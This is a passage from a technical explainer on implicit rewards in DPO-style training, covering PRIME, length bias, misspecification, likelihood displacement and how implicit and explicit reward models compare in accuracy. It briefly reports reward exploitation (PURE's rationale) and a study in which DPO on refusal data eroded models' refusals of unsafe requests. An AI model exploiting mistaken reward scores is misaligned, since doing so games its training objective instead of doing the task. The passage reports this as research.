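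The reward model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, at β = 0.05. Three models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the reward model picked the solution whose lowest step score was highest. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions.

| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No choice, one solution | 39.1% |
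| Log-probability under the untuned Llama model | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same data | 47.8% |
| Implicit reward, trained to classify answers as right or wrong | 48.4% |
| Best existing open process reward models | 49.1% |
| Implicit reward, trained with DPO | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as the classification version. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version did not improve it, perhaps because those labels are noisy. Leaving the reference model out when scoring reduced accuracy little or not at all. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reference model already gives good steps high probability, so dividing by that probability discards information that helps choose a solution.

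DPO training lowered the model's own accuracy on the problems from 45.2% to 25.8%. Accuracy could not have fallen at the optimum of a KL-regularized objective that rewards correct answers, because the optimal model's average reward is never below the reference model's. The tuned model was therefore far from that optimum, but its scores were still useful. Another loss, KTO, produced the worst scorer of the group and the only model that solved more problems than before training.

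### Training on the scores

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) uses these scores in a reinforcement learning method called PRIME. The policy, a scorer and a frozen reference model start as identical copies. In each round, the policy writes four solutions per problem and a program checks them. Each token's reward is 0.05 times the log ratio of the scorer's probability to the reference model's. The scorer then trains on the checked solutions to predict which are correct, and the policy trains on a combination of the token rewards and the results of the program's check. The policy's KL coefficient is zero, so the scorer's log ratio doesn't describe what the policy is optimizing.

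A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 28.8% on seven math and coding benchmarks. Training it for 240 steps on the verdicts alone raised the average to 36.9%, and PRIME raised it to 41.0%. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to match the training reward of the verdict-only run, but each step took 28% longer, so it was about twice as fast overall.

The scorer has to keep learning as the policy changes. Cui and colleagues also trained one in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and then froze it. Its accuracy started high but fell as the policy's solutions moved away from the ones it was trained on. A scorer that started as a copy of the policy and trained along with it became more accurate over time.

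Cui and colleagues compare the token rewards to *reward shaping*, which speeds up learning without changing the best policy. The standard result requires shaping rewards to add up to the same total for every response to a prompt. PRIME's add up to the scorer's implicit reward for the whole response, which varies, so they also give the policy a second, learned estimate of the outcome. Cui and colleagues tried a version without this estimate, which only subtracts the running sum as a baseline. It averaged 36.6%, compared with 36.0% for a simple algorithm with no token scores and 37.8% for the same algorithm with PRIME's rewards. The gaps are small, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from the extra estimate of the outcome.

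Later work has found better sources of token rewards. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), PRIME averaged 36.0% on six benchmarks, 2.5 points above GRPO alone. SPRO, which uses the policy's own log ratio and so needs no separate scorer, averaged 2.4 points more than PRIME. The paper's own method, which takes token scores from a reward model trained on the correctness of individual steps, beat PRIME by 4.7 points. The paper attributes this gap to the quality of PRIME's scorer, which learns only from outcomes during the run.

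Other papers point to noise in these scores. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole conversation turns instead of tokens because token scores learned from outcomes vary a lot and often generalize poorly. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* separates scoring from text generation because the two tasks conflict, and that conflict fits the drop from 45.2% to 25.8% above. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, which puts most of the weight on the lowest-scoring step because summing imperfect step rewards lets a policy exploit any step with a mistakenly high score.

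The sign of a token's log ratio is also ambiguous without the response's outcome. A rising probability may mean training has made the model more confident in a mistake, so *EP-GRPO* (2026) interprets each token's log ratio together with whether the response did better or worse than others to the same prompt.

### When chance intervenes

An agent that searches the web or sends messages gets replies it doesn't control. Suppose a model at β = 1 can answer from memory for a reward of 1, or run a search that earns 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both choices are worth 1 on average, so the optimal model keeps the reference probabilities and both log ratios are zero. The log ratio for searching is therefore zero whether the search earned 2 or 0.

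Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. With random replies, the log ratio at the optimum still gives the exact soft advantage of each action, but its sum along a trajectory no longer gives the reward because it omits the changes in soft value caused by the replies. This omission may be preferable for judging an agent's decisions, since it leaves out luck.

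Oh and colleagues compute the score from published pairs of models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, without training anything. Selecting among attempts by this score worked better than using measures of the model's confidence or trained reward models. But reinforcement learning usually starts from a later checkpoint than the base version, so the ratio also includes the effect of every training stage in between. They advise against a reference model that is too distant, because generic differences between the models then dominate, or too close, because little signal remains.

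They also extend the method to models trained with clipping instead of a KL penalty, by proving that limiting each probability ratio keeps the KL divergence small. But staying close to the reference model doesn't put a model at the optimum. In the blue-sky example, one small step of ordinary gradient ascent already ranked B above C. For such models, the soft-advantage reading is an approximation of unknown quality.

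*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) scores each step of an agent against the previous version of the policy instead of the original model. It learns from comparisons of whole trajectories, so unlike PRIME, it doesn't need right-or-wrong outcomes.

### Long responses

At the exact optimum, an answer's length does not by itself affect its total log ratio. The token log ratios sum to (r − β log Z)/β, so two answers to the same prompt with the same reward have the same total even if one has 20 tokens and the other 2,000. In a trained model, every token's log ratio contains some error, and the errors add up. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.02 nats too much, the total is one nat too high for a 50-token answer and ten nats too high for a 500-token answer.

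*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) calls this a drawback specific to DPO, since an explicit reward model produces one number for the whole response. The paper argues that the misjudged rewards distort the gradient and make models wordier. It instead sums over an equal number of tokens sampled from each response in a pair.

People's preference for long answers adds to the problem. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO exploits length heavily, and links this to responses unlike those in the training data. Adding a length penalty improved length-controlled win rates by up to 20%. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes likelihoods so that wordiness counts for less, and reports outputs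 that are 10–40% shorter and better in quality. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes LIFT, which adds explicit length instructions to the training data.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO made their answers longer and raised their win rates on the standard benchmark. Win rates also rose when the models' answers were compared with answers of similar length, but by less.

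The simplest correction is to divide the log ratio by the number of tokens. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single model's log-probability, and Oh and colleagues average over tokens so that long trajectories don't score higher. Dividing by length also distorts a correct score. In the example, A, B and C have averages of −0.559, 0.220 and 0.720, so C's lead over B shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and B's lead over A shrinks to 0.78. Dividing helps when the errors that build up with length are larger than this distortion. Oh and colleagues found that no one way of combining token scores was always best, and picked the best one for each task.

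### Where the change concentrates

The KL divergence splits across positions as the log ratio does. In the example, the choice of first token accounts for 0.19 of the 0.25 nats, and the choice after S accounts for the other 0.06. Openings tend to matter because they determine much of what follows, but the same reasoning applies wherever a response can still go in different directions.

Most tokens can't contribute much to the divergence. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.99, its log ratio can't exceed 0.01 nats, and if that probability is 1, the tuned model's is too. Large positive values appear only where the reference model gave the token a moderate or low probability. Large negative values can appear anywhere, but the tuned model rarely writes those tokens, so they add little to the divergence. In the altered Reddit summary, the salary and the job title had large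 values, unlike the words around them.

Liu, Liu and Cohan found some of DPO's largest changes at the token that ends a response. Suppose the reference model stops after each sentence with probability 0.2, and training halves this to 0.1. The average answer then grows from five sentences to ten. Each decision to continue has a log ratio of 0.12 nats, and the decision to stop has one of −0.69. In a ten-sentence answer, nine continuations and one stop add up to 0.37 nats, so the total log ratio is small even though the average length has doubled.

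## Where trained models depart from the formula

The formula for the target distribution assumes that the tuned model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. A real language model has too few weights to represent every distribution over the possible responses, and training runs stop early or settle on something worse than the optimum. The log ratio can therefore differ from the reward, sometimes enough to rank responses in the wrong order.

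### Rewards that a network can't express

Each setting of a network's weights gives one set of log ratios, and so one implicit reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the network can't express the reward behind people's choices, DPO picks the expressible reward that best predicts those choices, with each pair of responses weighted by how often people compared it. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected. If the network can express the true reward, DPO can predict every pair perfectly, and it finds the same model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

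In their example, the best, middling and worst of three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The model has a single weight, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of 1/3. A positive θ makes the middling response more likely than the worst but the best response less likely than the worst. A negative θ does the reverse, so no value of θ makes both more likely than the worst.

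Apart from a constant, the implicit rewards of the middling, best and worst responses are βθ, −βθ and 0. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middling response and the worst. People prefer the middling one 73% of the time, since it is one point better, and DPO matches this with βθ = 1. The best response then has an implicit reward of −1, below the other two. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for large β, but the gaps between implicit rewards have the same form at any β, so the table uses β = 1 to make the effect easy to see.

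| Pairs that people compared | θ | Middling (2) | Best (3) | Worst (1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Nearly all middling against worst | 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| Nearly all middling against best | −0.5 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
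| Nearly all best against worst | −2 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 2.75 |
| Optimum of the KL-regularized objective with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

The data don't have to be extremely lopsided for this to go wrong. By the same arithmetic, θ ends up positive if people compare the middling and worst responses more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. Neither more data in the same proportions nor a better optimizer would help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum.

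Reinforcement learning with the true reward can't lower the average reward in this way. The network can represent the reference model, which earns 2 points with no penalty, so the best available model earns at least that. But this assumes that the separate reward model learned the true reward. A reward model is also a finite network fitted to the same comparisons, and its errors can also depend on which pairs people compared. A network with billions of weights is much less constrained than one with a single weight, so the example shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common.

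### Offsets for the part that doesn't fit

Their fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every response in the training data. The offsets are meant to absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express. Without a restriction, they could absorb all of it and the model would learn nothing, so AuxDPO penalizes offsets that would change the outcome of KL-regularized reinforcement learning if added to the reward.

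In the example, the middling and best responses must therefore have the same offset. Comparisons between those two then fix βθ at −0.5, and an offset of 1.5 for both explains their leads over the worst response. Every pair fits perfectly, so the comparison counts no longer affect the result. At β = 1 this gives the same model as the fourth row of the table, which is better than the reference model but short of the optimum in the last row. The fitted model matches the optimum only when β is large, which is the condition for the AuxDPO guarantee, but common DPO settings for β are small, such as 0.1 and 0.01.

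AuxDPO nevertheless did better than DPO in the main comparisons, where Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, and often did better when they trained only some layers. Before preference training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Preference training on questions from the same benchmark raised its score to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, raised it to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues also tested whether models give preferred responses the higher probability. On this test, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, got about 8% worse after DPO on general preferences and about 18% better after AuxDPO.

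AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, as we would expect if limited capacity were the problem. The offsets may help in other ways, for example by absorbing mislabeled comparisons, and we can't separate these effects using the scores.

### Preferred responses that lose probability

In the example, DPO made the best response less likely and a worse one more likely. More commonly, both responses in a pair lose probability. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between their log ratios, so it can fall even as both become less likely. Suppose people compare only A and B in the blue-sky example, and prefer B. If training moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, B's implicit reward is 1.72 higher than A's at β = 1, even though A and B have each lost more than half their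 probability to C.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, using one-token answers to a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred token and then ran DPO on one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

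| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None, only other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |

The probability shifts to answers with the opposite meaning when the two answers in the pair are similar. A language model has a vector for each token, and a token becomes more likely as its vector aligns more closely with the model's internal representation of the text so far. Training on a pair moves this representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

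An example with made-up coordinates shows how this can favor a word with the opposite meaning. Suppose the first coordinate measures how negative a word is and the second how common it is, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1.2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives the direction (−0.2, 1), where the first coordinate is small because the two words are almost equally negative. The dot product with this direction is 0.8 for "No" and 1.2 for "Yes", so training to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the score of "Yes" the most.

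For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two responses. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in subsets where the two responses in each pair were more similar, and gained probability in the least similar subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

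Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, explain the same effect through gradients. Let s_w and s_l be the directions in weight space that raise the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fastest. DPO pushes up along s_w and down along s_l with equal strength, so in a small step the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

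‖s_w‖² − ⟨s_w, s_l⟩.

The second term is large when the two directions are similar, as they typically are in fine-tuning. If the lengths are 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between the directions is 0.8, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and that of the rejected one by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 1.8. For the preferred response to rise and the rejected one to fall, the downward push would have to be between 0.4 and 0.625 times as strong as the upward one. Chen and colleagues' method rescales the two pushes during training to satisfy such a condition, and improved benchmark results in several settings. But training with unequal pushes no longer minimizes the DPO loss, so its result need not be the Bradley–Terry reward.

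### When displacement is harmless

A preferred response can also lose probability when the formula holds exactly. In the blue-sky example, B loses probability at β = 0.1 because C is better. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses before running DPO, which can make those responses resemble typical samples from the reference model. The log ratio averaged over the reference model's own samples is never above zero, so in that case the average log-probability of the preferred responses has to fall when DPO changes the model.

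Whether displacement does harm therefore depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless there. It did harm when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

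DPO on this data lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The original preferences always ranked refusing above complying, but the log ratios of the trained models favor complying on many prompts. Reading these ratios as a reward would therefore not recover the judge's preferences.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop, as did keeping up to 15%. Adding a term that imitates the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have sampled the harmful answers as they became common and given them low scores. DPO scores only the responses in its data, which for most prompts were both refusals, so the loss on those prompts did not penalize harmful answers.

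### Few valid answers at small β

Limited capacity also affects reinforcement learning, especially when the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the ideal case, where the target approaches the *filtered model* as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the reference model restricted to valid answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. At β = 0, this model and one that always gives the same valid answer score equally on the objective. At any small positive β, the filtered model scores higher.

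If a network can't represent the filtered model, the objective still ranks the models it can represent by their validity minus β times their KL divergence from the reference model. When β is small, a slight advantage in validity is enough to rank one model above another. A network can easily learn to always write the same valid answer, because it only has to memorize one next token at each position. Spreading probability over all valid answers in the right proportions is much harder.

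Dymetman computed this exactly for sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 are valid, and the reference model generates a valid one about 35% of the time. The tuned model chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it can't directly match the last token to the first. It can still produce valid sequences by repeating one token three times. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. All nine valid sequences had a reward of 1, but the log ratio was far higher for 000 than for the other eight.

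Other models of the same form came much closer to the filtered model. The best that Dymetman found had a total variation distance of 0.37 from it, compared with about 0.67 for the collapsed model. But closer models can produce more invalid outputs. Minimizing the KL divergence in the other direction, from the filtered model to the tuned one, gave a model whose outputs were valid only 39% of the time. The collapsed model is therefore preferable for getting one correct answer, but not for sampling many different ones.

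Dymetman also gave the model enough capacity to represent the filtered model. Gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed at small β, because the steep early reward for validity drove the model to a single answer first. Starting from a model trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. So a trained model can depart from the formula even when it has the capacity to match it, because training may not reach the optimum.

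### Popular answers grow faster

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason that training can move toward a single answer. With one adjustable score per outcome and ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward, the log odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. An outcome that the model already favors gets a larger update. Suppose two answers are equally correct, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 goes to wrong answers. With rewards of 1 and 0, both correct answers are 0.4 above the average, but the first gets an update of 0.16 and the second only 0.08. Their odds, which started at 2 to 1, move further apart.

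The paper's claim that collapse is an unavoidable consequence of maximizing average reward is too strong. As the wrong answers disappear, the correct ones have less advantage over the average, so the drift keeps slowing down. The factor p also comes partly from the update rule. Small KL-penalized steps from the current model lack this factor, so equally good answers keep their relative odds. With a KL penalty against a fixed reference model, if one of two equally good answers has gained more than the other, its adjusted reward is lower, which pulls the odds back toward their starting point.

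The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome. On three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO and a KL penalty found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers. When trained with the rescaled reward, it found 44%, 90% and 61%.

Rescaling also changes what a log ratio represents. Without a KL penalty, training settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards, regardless of the reference model. In the blue-sky example, these probabilities are 0 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/3 for C. C's log ratio is 2.3 nats above B's, whereas the formula would give a difference of 1 nat at β = 1.

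### The case against the implicit reward

Hu and colleagues argue that methods like DPO should not be built on the implicit reward. They object that DPO changes a reference model that was already ideal, and that as β shrinks, DPO ends up always giving the best response instead of matching the spread of people's preferences. Both objections apply to the KL-regularized objective itself, and perfect reinforcement learning would also end up always giving the best response as β shrinks.

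A third objection does concern DPO itself. With one label per pair, the loss has no finite minimum, so the same models minimize it in the limit whatever the reference model and β. In practice, tuned models still resemble the reference model, and more so at large β, but Hu and colleagues attribute this to side effects of training, such as early stopping and weight decay. These constraints also weaken the link to reinforcement learning, because DPO is derived from the optimum of an unconstrained problem.

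EXPO, an alternative to DPO, fits the tuned model's own probabilities and uses no implicit reward. In one version, the target for each comparison is a weighted average of people's choices and the reference model's odds. For example, if response C accounts for 7% of the reference model's answers that are either A or C, and people prefer C to A 88% of the time, then with equal weights the target for C is 47%. The target stays finite even with one label per pair. In a test with three responses and almost no weight on the reference model, EXPO recovered the ideal proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while DPO moved to always giving the first response. EXPO also got higher win rates than DPO, judged by GPT-4, when each was used to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue preferences.

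Defenders of DPO argue that the constraints that keep a DPO run from matching its formula also apply to reinforcement learning, which in earlier experiments gained much less reward than the exact optimum allows for the same divergence. They add that DPO does match the KL-regularized optimum when the network can express the reward and the data contain enough judgments of each pair. Their third argument is that dividing by the reference probability cancels most of the difference in probability that comes from length alone, whereas EXPO compares the raw probabilities of whole responses.

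The objection about single labels is harder to answer. Similar prompts with different labels can supply the balance that a single label lacks, but the result then depends on how the network generalizes, which the derivation leaves out.

### What a measured log ratio stands for

We can write the error exactly. For any tuned model, however it was trained,

β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β log Z(x) + β log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)].

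The left side always measures how much training changed a response's probability, in units of reward. It equals the reward minus the usual constant only if the last term is zero. The last term's average over the tuned model's own responses is β KL(π ‖ π*), which is also the gap between the model's objective value and the best possible value.

A model can nearly maximize the objective and still have large errors in its implicit rewards. Suppose training in the blue-sky example stops at probabilities of 0.55 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.15 for C. At β = 1 the objective is 0.51, close to the maximum of 0.56. The log ratios put C 0.92 above B, which is nearly right, but they put B only 0.42 above A, when the true gap is 1.

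The errors can be much larger for responses that the tuned model seldom writes. If a response has a probability of 1% at the optimum and the model stops giving it, keeping the others in proportion, the objective falls by only about 0.01β, but that response's implicit reward drops to minus infinity. Training therefore does very little to correct such an error. When a run comes close to its optimum, the log ratio is a good guide to the rewards of responses the tuned model often gives, but it can be badly wrong for those it has almost stopped giving.

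## How accurate the log ratio is as a reward model

Many uses of a reward model, such as picking the best of several answers or labeling new comparisons for training, require only that the better answer score higher. Researchers therefore measure *accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50%.

The obvious alternative to the implicit reward is an explicit reward model. Both can start from the same language model and minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same comparisons, but they compute the score differently. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, its *hidden representation*, and calculates next-token probabilities from it. An explicit reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation at the end of the response, using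 learned weights. The implicit reward adds up the log ratios of all the tokens.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from three open chat models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference data sets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that data set and on five other data sets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other data sets it was more accurate in over 90%, by about three percentage points on average. One 7-billion-parameter implicit model was more accurate than the explicit model on held-out pairs from its training data set (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on the other data sets (66.3% against 68.3%).

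Those data sets differ in several ways, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one experiment, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the same prompts but tested on responses from a different model. The implicit reward was less accurate in both.

There were exceptions. RewardBench is a benchmark of response pairs that cover chat, safety and reasoning. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on votes from the website Chatbot Arena scored 60.1% there with the implicit reward and 56.3% with an explicit one. With the other two training sets, the explicit model led by 68.5% to 61.6% and by 69.4% to 63.8%. The researchers who built RewardBench had also found that implicit rewards tend to generalize worse, according to Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

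### Checking an answer without being able to write it

Some researchers have suggested that implicit rewards are less accurate because they are harder to learn. To score correct solutions highly, a model has to raise their probability relative to wrong ones, so it might have to learn to write correct solutions. An explicit reward model only has to recognize them, which is often easier.

Razin and colleagues prove this reasoning wrong. Suppose every correct answer should have an implicit reward δ higher than every wrong answer. We can multiply the reference model's probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The result is the target distribution for a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its implicit reward has exactly the required gap. The rescaling only lowers probabilities, so the chance of writing a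 correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, and δ and β are both 1, the new model solves it fewer than three times in a billion, yet its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With β = 0.01, a one-point gap allows the success rate to grow by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, which is hardly a limit. But perfect ranking accuracy requires only a gap above zero, and at the same β, a gap of 0.01 allows a factor of only about 2.7.

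The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training finds it. To test whether it does, Razin and colleagues used *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route takes a few lookups, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every large network. Each of 1,000 training prompts described a network of ten points. The preferred response was a valid route, and the rejected one was an ordering of the points that relied on links the network didn't have.

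They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, and also trained it as an explicit reward model. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward from DPO ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. They then had the DPO model write one route for every network, and none was valid, even for the networks it had trained on. Ten points allow 181,440 round trips, and few of them are valid in any one network, so the reference model had almost no chance of writing a valid one. Training can reduce the DPO loss by making invalid routes less likely, even if valid ones remain unlikely. The earlier experiment in which DPO made a model worse at solving math problems but useful for scoring solutions is consistent with this.

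### Scores that depend on particular words

Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on which words a response uses than explicit rewards do. To show why, they analyze a single training step in a simplified case where training changes only the last layer and the hidden representations stay fixed.

For an explicit model, a step on one pair changes the score of any other response in proportion to

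⟨h, h_w − h_l⟩,

where h, h_w and h_l are the representations of the other response, the preferred response and the rejected response. The score rises if the other response is more closely aligned with the preferred one than with the rejected one. These representations encode much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response can gain even if it shares no words with it.

The last layer of the model behind an implicit reward has separate weights for each token in the vocabulary. A training step therefore affects another response through every pairing of one of its tokens with a token from the training pair. The effect of each pairing is the similarity of the texts before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. For the preferred response, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens are the same and often negative if they are different words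 that could fill the same place, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of its alternatives.

Suppose a model is about to write one word and gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "no" 0.3, "certainly" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. It is then trained to prefer "yes" to "no". A small training step changes the four log-probabilities in proportion to 0.9 for "yes", −1.1 for "no", and −0.1 for "certainly" and "nope". Neither of the last two words is in the training pair, and their log-probabilities fall equally, so the implicit reward doesn't rank one above the other.

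Razin and colleagues prove that if all training responses are one token long and the representations are fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% on any pair of tokens that did not appear as training responses, however long training continues. An explicit reward model eventually learns the direction that separates preferred from rejected representations by the widest margin, so it correctly ranks at least the new pairs that this direction ranks correctly.

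The implicit reward can do worse than guessing on longer responses. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "Considering the statement, I say no". Agreement was always the preferred answer. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, with 80 prompts, and tested them on the same responses and on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

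The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit rewards about 2% of the time. Other learning rates and values of β from 0.005 to 0.1 gave similar results.

An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward put nearly every pair in the wrong order. The analysis of the training step suggests why. Raising the probability of "yes" after "A truthful reply is" lowers the probability of "certainly" there, and probably also after similar openings such as "My response would be". Lowering the probability of "no" after "I say" raises the probability of "nope" after similar openings. The agreeing paraphrase therefore becomes less likely and the disagreeing one more likely.

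This test is unusually favorable to the explicit models because the language models' representations already separated agreement from disagreement before any reward training. The direction that best divided the training responses also ranked all the paraphrases correctly in the chat models, and about 97% of them in the base models.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then used realistic data and six open chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains solutions to math problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

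| Test pairs | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: implicit | Trained on math: explicit | Trained on math: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
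| RewardBench, math | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on chat, the explicit models were more accurate on chat in all four versions, but the implicit rewards were 22 points more accurate on RewardBench's math pairs and 8 points more accurate on its code pairs. After training on math, the two were equally accurate on RewardMATH, but on RewardBench's math pairs the explicit models were almost perfect and the implicit rewards were close to chance.

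The implicit rewards ranked RewardBench's math pairs much better after training on chat than after training on math. The models trained on math apparently learned features of RewardMATH's wording that didn't carry over to other solutions. Razin and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better on a subject they weren't trained on.

The ten-point gap on UltraFeedback itself is also larger than expected from Lin and colleagues' near tie on familiar data. Razin and colleagues attribute it to the same cause, since a new response to a similar prompt has a similar meaning but different wording. The amount of data may also matter, because a model that has memorized a small training set can depend more on its exact words. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs until both kinds of model ranked over 99% of them correctly, whereas Lin and colleagues made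 one or two passes over much larger data sets.

Other differences between the two kinds of model don't seem to explain the results. The pattern stayed the same when Razin and colleagues tried explicit models that average the representations at every token instead of using only the last one, and when they tried implicit rewards without a reference model. It also stayed much the same when they replaced the explicit models with models that judge whether a response is correct, using the probability of "Yes" as the score.

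### Fitting the answer to the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on whether they adapt to what a user wants. Each of its 1,097 tasks has four responses in different styles and a set of prompts written to suit each response. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, a terse, formal definition suits a prompt about legal documents, and a long, casual explanation suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

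A reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of the pairs right, because each response in a pair is the better one for its own prompt. It would also pick the best of four responses exactly 25% of the time.

| Reward model | Type | Pairs correct | Best of four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
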